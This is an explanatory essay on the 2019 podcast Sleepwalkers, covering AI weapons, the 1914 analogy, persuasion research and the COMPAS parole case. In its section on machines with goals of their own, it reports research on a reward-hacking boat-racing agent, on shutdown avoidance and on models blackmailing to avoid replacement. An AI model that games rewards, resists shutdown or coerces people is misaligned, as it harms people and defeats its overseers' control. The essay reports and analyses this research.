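# Oz Woloshyn and the Sleepwalkers Podcast on the Social Consequences of AI

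## Oz Woloshyn, Karah Preiss and the idea behind Sleepwalkers

*Sleepwalkers* is a podcast about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on private life, work, politics and war. iHeartRadio released the ten main episodes between May and July 2019 and added a few bonus episodes later. Oz Woloshyn, a journalist and producer, hosted the show with Karah Preiss. They made it more than three years before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed, and much of the season concerns software that sorts, scores and predicts in dating apps, face recognition, medical scans and risk assessments of prisoners.

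Woloshyn had worked as a producer and writer for Vice, PBS and Bloomberg. The launch announcement, iHeartMedia's *New iHeartRadio Original Podcast “Sleepwalkers” Explores the AI Revolution* (2019), describes him as an Emmy and Peabody Award winner but does not name the winning productions. The trade publication Radio Ink repeated the credit in *You Won’t Sleep Through This!*, also without naming the productions. Preiss had hosted *Talk Nerdy To Me*, a science show at The Huffington Post, and co-founded Belletrist, a community for book lovers, mainly on social media. Woloshyn went on to co-found the podcast company Kaleidoscope and host *TechStuff*, a much older technology podcast.

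### The launch and the season

iHeartMedia owns a large network of American radio stations, and it used them. The first episode went out on those stations on the night of May 1, 2019, and reached podcast apps the next day. Conal Byrne, who ran the company's podcast division, spoke of "hundreds of millions of listeners", which is the reach of the stations and says little about how many people heard the show. The announcement promised a weekly programme in which Woloshyn would interview technology executives, politicians and authors, with ordinary listeners describing how the technology had touched their own lives.

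The episode notes for iHeartRadio's *Sleepwalkers* give the running order of the season.

| Episode | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Opening episode | What online dating, terrorism and screen addiction have in common |
| 2. Chocolate Chicken Chicken Cake | Software that writes films, poems, music and recipes |
| 3. The Watchmen | Surveillance in China and the US, and prediction in criminal justice |
| 4. Poker Face | Machines that read human emotion |
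| 5. Truth to Power | Disinformation and AI-doctored video |
| 6. The New Deal | Technology companies that take on the work of governments |
| 7. Dull, Dirty, Dangerous | Robots, jobs and the food supply |
| 8. What Could Possibly Go Wrong? | Autonomous weapons |
| 9. Algorithm, M.D. | Diagnosis, genomes and brain signals |
| 10. Deus Ex Machina | What remains distinctively human, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari |

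The show is named after a catastrophe, but its tone is fairly sunny. The notes advertise "the thrill of the AI revolution", and most episodes pair a danger with a benefit. The episode on emotion-reading machines covers both fears of a *Minority Report* future and the prospect of better end-of-life care, and the one on doctored video includes people who use the technique for good. One listener commented that the show could easily have focused on doomsday and robots taking over, but had instead made them more comfortable with the technology. This is only one comment, but it fits the publicity. iHeartMedia said the series would reveal how people can use AI "without letting it take over completely", which implies that AI may still take over a good deal.

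### Prediction from past data

The hosts explained the technology simply. In *Poker Face*, Woloshyn describes "the power of machine learning to find patterns and make predictions", and expects that power to grow just as cameras and other sensors become small and cheap. The bonus episode *AI & Us* reduces AI to statistics: people use data to make predictions, then build those predictions into products and services.

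Machine learning, in this sense, starts from past cases whose outcomes are already known. To build a program that spots breast cancer, engineers might collect thousands of old scans, each labelled with what doctors eventually found. The program makes a prediction for each scan, compares it with the label, and adjusts a large set of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. After many rounds, the numbers encode the features of the images that tend to go with cancer, without anyone having written a rule for what a tumour looks like. The program can then score new scans.

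The program's numbers have no labels, so even its engineers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. This is called the black box problem, and the hosts raised it after the first season: "We can't tell what neural networks are doing yet". A neural network, the usual form for such systems, is a program built from layers of simple calculations. Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside these networks, but nobody can yet fully explain a large one.

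The other difficulty is that the past cases come from people. A program that learns from old hiring decisions will learn the habits of the managers who made them, good or bad. This lends some support to the hosts' central contention that our creations reflect us, so we have to decide deliberately how they behave. Leaving the program uncorrected is also a choice, since it will then apply the same habits to new candidates.

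The contention is weaker for systems that learn by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It reflected its makers only in the goal and rules they gave it. A designer can still get the goal or rules badly wrong, but looking for human prejudice in the data will not catch that mistake.

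### The title and the summer of 1914

The hosts took their title from *The Sleepwalkers: How Europe Went to War in 1914* (2012), by Christopher Clark, an Australian historian at Cambridge. Woloshyn asked on the show whether people are now at a similar moment with AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and a guest in the episode on weapons, thought so. He said that railway timetables and mobilization plans had pulled the leaders of 1914 into war. In his view, we understand AI no better than they understood their technology, and we will lose control in similar ways.

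The sequence he had in mind took thirty-seven days. Clark retells it in *The First Calamity*, a 2013 article for the London Review of Books. On June 28, 1914, Bosnian Serb students killed Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria its support on July 5. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum, rejected the reply and declared war. Russia mobilized to defend Serbia, Germany mobilized against Russia and France, and by August 4 Britain had joined the war. Clark thinks no other crisis in history has matched its complexity and speed of escalation.

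Clark spread responsibility for the war widely rather than looking for a culprit. Since the 1960s, most historians had at least partly agreed with the German scholar Fritz Fischer and held that Germany bore more of the blame than the other powers. Clark paid much closer attention than was usual to Serbia, Russia and France. He described a chain of decisions in several capitals, none of them inevitable, by men who accepted the risk of a general war without seeking one. They had taken such risks before and avoided war. He called them "watchful but unseeing" because they followed their rivals' moves closely but did not see what they were about to cause.

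This account differs from Danzig's. The idea that timetables dragged Europe into war belongs more to A. J. P. Taylor, the British historian who wrote *War by Timetable* in 1969, than to Clark, who put the diplomats and their choices back at the centre. Most of Clark's critics agree with him on this point. In *Guilt or Responsibility?*, a 2015 review of the debate, the historian Annika Mombauer reports that scholars no longer see the war as the product of alliance systems, arms races or other impersonal forces. Mombauer is herself part of the dispute and leans towards Fischer, but she lists this among the few points on which the field has settled. Sean McMeekin, who blames Russia more than most do, supports this view by arguing that conscription and the arms race were just as advanced during the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, which did not end in a European war.

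Part of Danzig's mechanism still holds. Germany's only plan for a war on two fronts, the Schlieffen Plan, required its army to beat France before Russia could fully mobilize, so each day Russia spent gathering troops left Germany less time. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian and critic of Clark, accepts that this strict timetable left politicians in Berlin very little room to negotiate. Historians also disagree about whether Russia's plans allowed the partial mobilization that its ministers ordered in late July. McMeekin calls it a fiction, arguing that no such option existed, while Krumeich regards it as armed diplomacy that kept talks possible.

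The plans gave governments less time to think once the crisis had begun, but they do not explain why the governments let it get that far. Austria ordered its river gunboats to prepare on July 21, before it had delivered the ultimatum, and shelled Belgrade on July 29, while mediation proposals were still pending, though no railway timetable required it to do either.

### Were they asleep?

The word "sleepwalkers" has itself drawn criticism. Clark's book sold some 200,000 copies in Germany within about half a year, and many readers there took it as an acquittal. The Irish Times' *Historians' dispute* reported that younger German historians applauded the book, while older ones were warier. Sönke Neitzel, one of the younger historians, found the case for shared guilt very convincing. Heinrich August Winkler (2014), in *And deliver us from the war guilt*, complained of a wave of revisionism. According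 to an article for Oxford University Press (2014), Krumeich and John Röhl accused Clark of playing down what Germany's political and military leaders had done. Mombauer adds that Clark leaves out much of the surviving evidence of German scheming before the war.

Others object more to the metaphor than to the distribution of blame. Gordon Martel, who sees the choices of July 1914 as rational and carefully calculated, writes, "They did not walk in their sleep. They knew what they were doing." Michael Epkenhans would like historians to drop the word "sleepwalkers." Even Jörn Leonhard, who shares much of Clark's view that all the governments contributed, says the protagonists were not sleepwalkers if that means they acted unconsciously.

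The two sides are closer than the quarrel suggests, though, on the limits of what the leaders knew. Mombauer finds general agreement that nobody in power wanted a war of several years with casualties on that scale. Krumeich thinks the leaders would have behaved differently had they foreseen Verdun and the Somme. Holger Afflerbach, another German historian, traces the war to "carelessness caused by overconfidence". He argues that Europe had avoided a great war for so long that its statesmen assumed they could do it again.

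The people who build AI are plainly aware of the danger. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and then they continued their work. If sleepwalking means drifting along unaware of the risk, the word is wrong for them, much as Martel says it is wrong for the statesmen of 1914.

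But talking openly about danger does not excuse the people building AI, since the men of 1914 talked about war all the time. Clark called them "watchful but unseeing", and people can likewise name a risk, even sign a statement about it, without being able to picture what it would be like or know which decision will turn out to matter. Afflerbach's point about overconfidence seems the most useful part of the history, because each release of a more powerful system that ends without disaster makes the next one look safer, whether or not it is.

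The title fits the audience better than it fits the industry. In the notes to the first episode, the question "what exactly are we sleepwalking into?" is followed by subjects such as dating apps and screens, which people take up one at a time without ever deciding on the combination. But the "we" puts the person who installs an app in the same position as the company that designed it, and the German reception of Clark's book gives some idea of where that can lead. In a survey in January 2014, at the height of the book's success, 58 percent of Germans blamed every participating nation for the war, and only 19 percent gave Germany the main responsibility. The survey cannot show that the book changed anyone's mind, but it does show how comfortable shared blame can be for those most responsible. The deliberate decisions that the hosts call for have to be made by particular people.

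Danzig's remark about understanding is the strongest part of the comparison, and if anything he was too gentle. The general staffs knew their timetables thoroughly because they had written them, while the civilians discovered late how little room the plans left. With AI, even the engineers can build and test a network without being able to say how it arrives at its answers. They have more time than the thirty-seven days of 1914, and no single order sets everything in motion. A company that does not understand its system can still wait before using it, so if people lose control as Danzig expected, somebody will probably have decided not to wait.

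## What the expert guests argued about weapons, manipulation and power

Danzig compared AI with 1914 in the *Sleepwalkers* episode on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human permission. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2019), a notice from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the other guests as Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the Pentagon research agency DARPA; Paul Scharre, author of a book on autonomous weapons; and Jonathan Wilson, a former Navy SEAL. All four came from the American defence world, so they knew its weapons well but could only guess how a rival would behave. The hosts also chose the guests and edited the interviews. Listeners heard informed argument, which is valuable but is a different kind of evidence from a test or a documented case.

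### The goatherd and the toothbrush

Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he later led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. On *Sleepwalkers* he described watching a man with goats through his rifle scope in Afghanistan. He could not tell whether the man was harmless or was reporting the Americans' position by radio. When the man began to sing, Scharre reasoned that nobody would sing a military report, and left him alone.

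A machine might have detected a man near a patrol, apparently talking, and treated both facts as evidence against him. Engineers could add singing as a sign of innocence, but only if someone thought of it first. Scharre did not need a rule about singing because he knew how people behave when they are alone and bored.

His book *Army of None* (2018) describes a harder case. A girl of five or six circled his team with her goats while carrying a radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, so a machine built to follow them exactly could have treated her as a lawful target. The soldiers never considered shooting her. Better sensors would help with the goatherd, but they wouldn't resolve the girl's case, because a machine could identify everything correctly and still shoot her.

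Prabhakar gave the example of photo-captioning software that labelled a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. The program had probably learned from many more pictures of children with bats than of babies with toothbrushes. It may do well on average and still make an error that no adult would make. Because of the black box problem, engineers cannot simply look up the faulty step, so they have trouble predicting which pictures will fool it. DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, while Prabhakar ran the agency.

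Some autonomous weapons avoid much of this difficulty by targeting something easier to identify than a person. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, targets radars, which it can identify by their signals, whereas a fighter can look identical to a goatherd. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, without needing to know where the radar is or even whether there is one. The drone circles for a couple of hours, and if it picks up a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, it dives into the source and explodes. But it cannot detect whether an enemy has placed the radar beside a hospital.

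### Danzig's case against the human in the loop

Danzig thought the usual reassurance, keeping a human in the loop, was a weak safeguard. A human is in the loop when a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect.

Danzig first argued that machines can detect and respond faster than a person can check them, so an army that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. Commanders therefore have an incentive to shorten the check until it means very little. The person also relies on information that other machines have already filtered. If the software has labelled a toothbrush as a bat, the officer sees a report of a bat. Danzig's last example was a president with perhaps fifteen minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. No president can inspect the satellites and software behind the warning in that time, so the president mostly has to trust the system that the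 approval is supposed to check.

An incident in the Iraq War supports him, because having humans in the loop did not prevent a fatal mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

The best-known case on the other side is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false. The satellites had misread sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov doubted the computer because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. A person can therefore be a real safeguard, given some independent knowledge and enough time to use it. Danzig argues that faster weapons and more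 heavily processed information take away both.

Danzig set out the full argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a paper for CNAS. The US military seeks better technology than its rivals partly to deter attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. New systems are complex and opaque, and they interact with other systems in ways their designers cannot test beforehand. Rivals then copy them, often with less money or concern for safety. Danzig concluded that the United States would at times lose control of what it had built, and that human approval would offer little protection, and less over time. He wanted the military to plan for accidents and to work on them with its adversaries, who would suffer from them too, but he did not ask it to give up the technology.

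His argument is strongest against the person who approves a shot at the last moment. It is much weaker against the people who decide, days or years earlier, what a weapon may attack and where they will use it, because they have time to think.

### Limits that a rival might refuse

Scharre wanted to build limits into the weapon itself as a safeguard. Designers can restrict where a weapon operates, how long it stays active and what kinds of target it may strike. If the weapon makes a mistake, these limits keep the mistake from spreading.

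A rival may refuse such limits, fearing that they will make its weapons slower or less useful. Inspectors would also struggle to catch cheating. They can count missiles, but a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval.

Scharre has worried in particular about what he calls a "flash war". He takes the idea from the stock market, where in May 2010 trading programs helped drive American share prices down several percent within minutes, before they mostly recovered. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no similar authority could halt two hostile armies, so each would have to trust the other to stop.

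Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and an expert group had until the end of 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. No treaty specifically on these weapons is in force.

Prabhakar responded to the pessimism by saying that technology has, on the whole, made life better. This is hard to dispute as history, and it is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop research altogether. But it does little to address Danzig's worry about rare disasters, because a long record of improvement provides little evidence about them, especially when the weapons are new.

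### Harari and the hackable human

The historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared in the last main episode, *Deus Ex Machina*, on July 4, 2019. He argued that a company or government can manipulate people without a perfect model of them. It only has to use an algorithm to know them better than they know themselves, which is not hard with most people. Harari has often used himself as the example. He realised at twenty-one that he was gay, and he thinks a program that tracked his gaze could have detected this years earlier. A company with that knowledge could have aimed advertising at a desire he had not yet recognised.

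At Davos in January 2020 he summarized the argument as a formula in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. He did not mean it as exact mathematics, but multiplying the terms implies that if any one of them is close to zero, so is the result, which explains why he put such emphasis on who owns data.

On the show he offered four remedies. People should get to know themselves better, so that the algorithm has less of an advantage over them. Engineers should build AI that works for the individual and guards against manipulation by others. Governments should regulate the ownership of data. And people should join organizations, because fifty people can do far more by cooperating than by worrying alone. The last remedy is the most practical, since self-knowledge takes a long time and people can't easily check whether an AI meant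 to protect them is acting in their interest.

Prabhakar doubted that human behaviour would ever be fully predictable. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, gives her some support. The researchers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for when the children were fifteen. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs.

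Still, Harari's claim requires only that an algorithm be wrong about people less often than they are about themselves. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell came closer to testing this in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Given enough Facebook likes, their program judged people's personalities better than friends did, and with about 300 likes it matched spouses. But the study measured accuracy against each person's own answers to a questionnaire, so that comparison could not show that the program knew people better than they knew themselves. The program's ratings did predict a few outside facts better than people's own ratings, which supports Harari's claim in those cases.

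### Does personal knowledge make a machine more persuasive?

Harari's argument depends on an algorithm knowing someone and being able to use that knowledge to change what they think or do. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second part on a very large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), published in *Science*.

Researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. In some versions they gave the model personal information about the participant, and in others they trained it to tailor its arguments.

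Personalization added less than one percentage point. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The best instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the chatbot moved opinions by about 16 points on average, a large shift for a short conversation about politics. It also made far more false statements, with nearly a third of its factual claims inaccurate.

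The danger Harari described is real, but the knowledge of personal data he stressed added very little to the chatbots' persuasiveness. They changed people's minds without knowing much about them, so a law on data ownership would have left most of the effect in place.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the mechanism altogether. First, the models had only a few questionnaire answers, not years of data on searches, purchases and eye movements. Second, personal information did appear to help in a smaller experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. The model was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew basic facts such as its opponent's age and politics, but not clearly so without them. Hackenburg's sample is more than eighty times larger and covers many more models and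 issues, so it deserves more weight on political opinion. Neither experiment tested Harari's own example, the quiet steering of desires over years.

### Companies that govern

*The New Deal* shifted the focus from what AI can do to who controls it. Its guests included Lina Khan, Jamie Susskind and Jack Clark, who had each already published or acted on a view of private power.

Khan, a legal scholar, was already known for *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). American courts had come to judge monopoly mainly by its effect on consumer prices. Khan argued that this test misses a company like Amazon, which can keep prices low while it runs the marketplace its competitors depend on and collects data on their sales. She later chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, which sued Amazon in 2023, so she probably had a better chance than any other *Sleepwalkers* guest to put her argument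 into practice. In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, Krugman (2026) counts her among the most influential thinkers on antitrust.

In *Future Politics* (2018), Susskind, a British barrister, pointed out that software can enforce a rule by making it impossible to break. This gives the companies that write it a kind of power that market share does not measure. A driver can decide to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital and argue about the fine later, but a passenger in a self-driving car programmed not to speed has no such choice. The company that wrote the code has already made the decision, without a public vote or a judge's ruling.

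Clark was then policy director at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but it held back the full version until November for fear of misuse. This was a good example of private rule-making because, whether or not the caution was justified, a company had decided by itself what the public could safely have. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, another AI company that makes decisions of this sort.

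*Truth to Power*, the episode on faked video, dealt with power over what people believe. A few months earlier, in The Pew Charitable Trusts' podcast episode *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2019), one of its guests, the computer scientist Hany Farid, had said he feared that once anyone can fake a video, anyone can also dismiss a real one as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues later tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. Farid's fear about video was premature, though the result may not last, because the researchers ran their experiments before convincing fake video became cheap to make.

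### Work, and the interests of the guests

In January 2019 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within fifteen years. Woloshyn repeated the forecast that June in iHeartRadio's *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2019). Lee's forecast included office work such as approving loans. He expected the safest jobs to be those in which people want a human, such as nursing and childcare. He proposed taxing away some of the gains of the very rich and creating more jobs of this kind for people who lose theirs. The hosts saw a weakness in the proposal, since most of this work is badly paid now.

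George Kantor, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an orchard that might employ a dozen people all year and bring in a hundred more for the harvest. He would prefer twenty permanent workers with machines, better skills and higher pay. If the harvest lasts about a month, the eight extra permanent jobs contain almost as much work as the hundred seasonal ones, but the other ninety-two workers have to look elsewhere. Forecasts that count only the total amount of work would not show that loss.

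The episode also shows that experts have interests. Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute argued for technology that protects drivers rather than replacing them, and said that other companies were pursuing driverless taxis because of the money. Woloshyn pointed out that Toyota's own business is selling cars. Lee was even more candid. When asked why he stayed optimistic, he said that predictions can be self-fulfilling, so leaders should describe a good future and encourage others to build it. That may be sound leadership, but his optimism was partly meant to persuade people, which makes it less reliable as a forecast.

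### Machines with goals of their own

In nearly all of these arguments, people cause the harm by building a weapon carelessly, manipulating voters, or keeping the profits. Even when Danzig spoke of losing control, he meant accidents and systems that interact in unexpected ways. *Sleepwalkers* devoted no episode to the possibility that an AI system might pursue its own goal against its makers' wishes. The episode notes, which survive in the feed that Kaleidoscope's podcast *kill switch* later took over, do not mention it either. In the jobs episode, the hosts mentioned a "robot apocalypse in the distant future" only to contrast it with job losses that had already begun.

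The idea was well known by then. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal if it is off. The system need not hate anyone or be conscious. Clark and Dario Amodei had described a small, harmless example of a related problem in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

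The omission looks larger now than it did in 2019, when it was reasonable to spend more time on face recognition and disinformation because they were already affecting people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen leading models control of email at an invented company, where the models learned that they were about to be replaced. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs in one version of the scenario. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the result makes Danzig's doubts about the human in the loop more serious. He assumed that machines would filter a person's information badly by accident, and a system with a goal of its own could have a reason to do it on purpose.

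## What the show's reported cases and site visits showed

The guests on *Sleepwalkers* mostly argued about what AI might do. The hosts also talked to people whom software had already affected, visited a police headquarters and tried out devices. A reported case can prove that a harm is possible and often show how it came about, but it can't show how common the harm is, because producers look for striking stories and pass over uneventful ones.

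The show's most detailed case is that of Glenn Rodriguez, in *The Watchmen* (May 16, 2019), an episode on surveillance and prediction. Rodriguez spent about twenty-six years in prison in New York and blames a computer score for the last few months.

### Glenn Rodriguez and question 19

Rodriguez had lost both parents by the age of three, and his grandmother raised him. At sixteen he took part in a robbery at a car dealership in Queens and shot and killed a man who worked there. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. He told the hosts that he was violent during his early years in prison because other prisoners respected little else. In his mid-twenties he began to work towards parole. He trained service dogs for wounded veterans, took college classes and went eleven years without a disciplinary report, although prisoners could get one for something as minor as an untied shoelace.

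Before Rodriguez's parole hearing, a member of the prison staff filled in the questionnaire for COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners and defendants for several kinds of risk. The staff member answered no to every listed offence from the previous twenty-four months, but yes to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". When Rodriguez objected, the man explained that his instructions were to answer yes if there had been misbehaviour at any point.

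The parole board turned Rodriguez down in July 2016, after a hearing he remembers lasting less than five minutes. Rebecca Wexler, a Legal Aid lawyer he wrote to from prison, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). She quotes the board's concern about his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". The hosts described COMPAS only as a way of predicting new crimes, but this score was about behaviour in prison, where Rodriguez had kept a clean record for more than a decade.

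Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. Unlike in the black box problem, the company could presumably have explained the score but chose not to. Rodriguez had to work out the weighting by comparing forms with other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

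A rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody changed it. In January 2017, Rodriguez went back to the board with the same score. One commissioner noted that Rodriguez was sixteen at the time of the crime and still young enough to rebuild his life, and the board granted parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017).

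COMPAS processed a misleading answer as its designers intended, and Rodriguez had no way to get the answer corrected. A more sophisticated program would not necessarily have helped him.

### Did the board trust the computer?

The hosts used the case to explain automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's output without questioning what went into it. Their example was a driver who follows a GPS into the ocean. Jason Tashea, the legal journalist who introduced them to Rodriguez, blamed a belief that mathematics is free of human prejudice. Rodriguez's explanation was that no commissioner wants to release someone against the score and then have to answer for it if something goes wrong.

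The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Teaching commissioners how the score fails could help if they believe it, but training will change very little if they doubt the score and find it useful for deflecting blame.

Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, offer some evidence for the second explanation. Their report for the Vera Institute of Justice, which argues for fewer people in prison, is based on the transcripts of 168 parole denials in New York. In 85 percent of these denials, the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. In 60 percent, the board gave the original crime as its only reason. The sample contains only denials, all of people serving life sentences, so it can't show how often the board overrides a score in general. But it does show that commissioners can disregard a score that favours release, which looks more like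 caution than blind trust.

It also complicates one of the hosts' best arguments, that software built on past data cannot account for people changing, as Scrooge did in *A Christmas Carol*. The staff member's answer to Question 19 fits that complaint exactly. But in most of the denials that Heller and colleagues read, the software had rated the prisoner a low risk, and it was the commissioners who kept returning to the crime, which the prisoner could not change.

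Rodriguez eventually got out because people could set the score aside. Louisiana has since removed that possibility for many prisoners. In April 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that a new state law bars anyone with a moderate or high risk rating from pleading their case before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, had such ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. The ratings come from a different program than COMPAS. According to WRKF (2026), a Louisiana public radio station, that program does not consider efforts at rehabilitation, and its designers did not intend it for individual parole decisions. No other state uses a score as an automatic bar to parole.

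ProPublica later found that parole hearings in Louisiana fell from 1,785 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 714 in his first two years. The score doesn't account for the whole drop, because other new restrictions also contributed. Still, the score is a more serious problem than automation bias, because a commissioner who recognizes its flaws has no power to override it.

### "Twice as often"

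After telling Rodriguez's story, the hosts said that COMPAS wrongly labels black defendants as likely reoffenders at twice the rate of white defendants. They took this from ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. The investigation covered a different state and stage of the justice system from Rodriguez's case, and a different COMPAS score from the one that hurt him, so his case is not evidence for the claim and does not depend on it.

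For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters compared the scores of about 7,200 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did, it had wrongly rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. The hosts' claim is therefore accurate if it refers to people who did not reoffend.

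Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data processing that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it made little difference to the two error rates.

Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own figures roughly supported this. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Northpointe was looking at how often flagged defendants reoffended, while ProPublica had looked at how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged.

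An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In Group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in Group B, 300 will. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool catches | 300 | 180 |
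| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly | 40% | 17% |

The tool fully meets Northpointe's test of fairness, but among people who don't reoffend, it is more than twice as likely to flag those in Group A as those in Group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes, and those mistakes are spread over a smaller number of people who don't reoffend.

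Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Her formula links four quantities:

Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. This gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 percent, for Group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6, or about 17 percent, for Group B. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, an imperfect tool cannot have the same rates of both kinds of error in both groups. In the Florida data, p was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

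Improving the tool for Group A alone would not remove the conflict. Suppose it still caught 300 reoffenders in that group but wrongly flagged only 17 percent of the people who would not reoffend. It would then flag about 386 people, of whom 78 percent would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of those flagged in Group B. A judge would have good reason to take a flag more seriously for someone in Group A, which Northpointe's test is meant to prevent.

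*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reached a similar result for scores that express a probability rather than a yes or no. The paper set three conditions for fairness. A given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Replacing the software with a judge would not solve the problem, because the proof also applies to risk estimates made without a computer.

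The proofs don't show that COMPAS is fair, because they take the reoffending rates as given. The Florida records count arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. The proofs also don't justify jailing people based on a fairly weak prediction. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, the computer scientist mentioned earlier for his warning about faked video, found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

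The proofs show that engineers cannot make a score fair in every sense at once. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter more, and that depends partly on what happens to the people the score flags. As Chouldechova notes, some agencies use risk scores to direct help to people, and a mistaken offer of help does far less damage than a mistaken refusal of parole.

### Inside the New York police

The hosts also visited New York Police Department (NYPD) headquarters to meet Benjamin Singleton, its director of analytics. He said that every NYPD program keeps a record of who looked at what, and that officers had got into trouble for misusing the systems. He was interested in statistical tests of whether an algorithm is fair, but he didn't say which kind of fairness the department would choose. He seemed most enthusiastic about using machine learning to give officers better information quickly,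 such as a warning on their phones about a recent violent incident at the address they were approaching.

Singleton described a team of trained detectives who run surveillance camera images through a facial recognition program and then investigate the possible matches. A match alone does not give the police legal grounds for an arrest. The NYPD had no explicit written policy at the time. In response to a further question, it issued a statement denying that it had ever made an arrest or brought a prosecution "on the basis of facial recognition" and saying it had no interest in wholesale surveillance.

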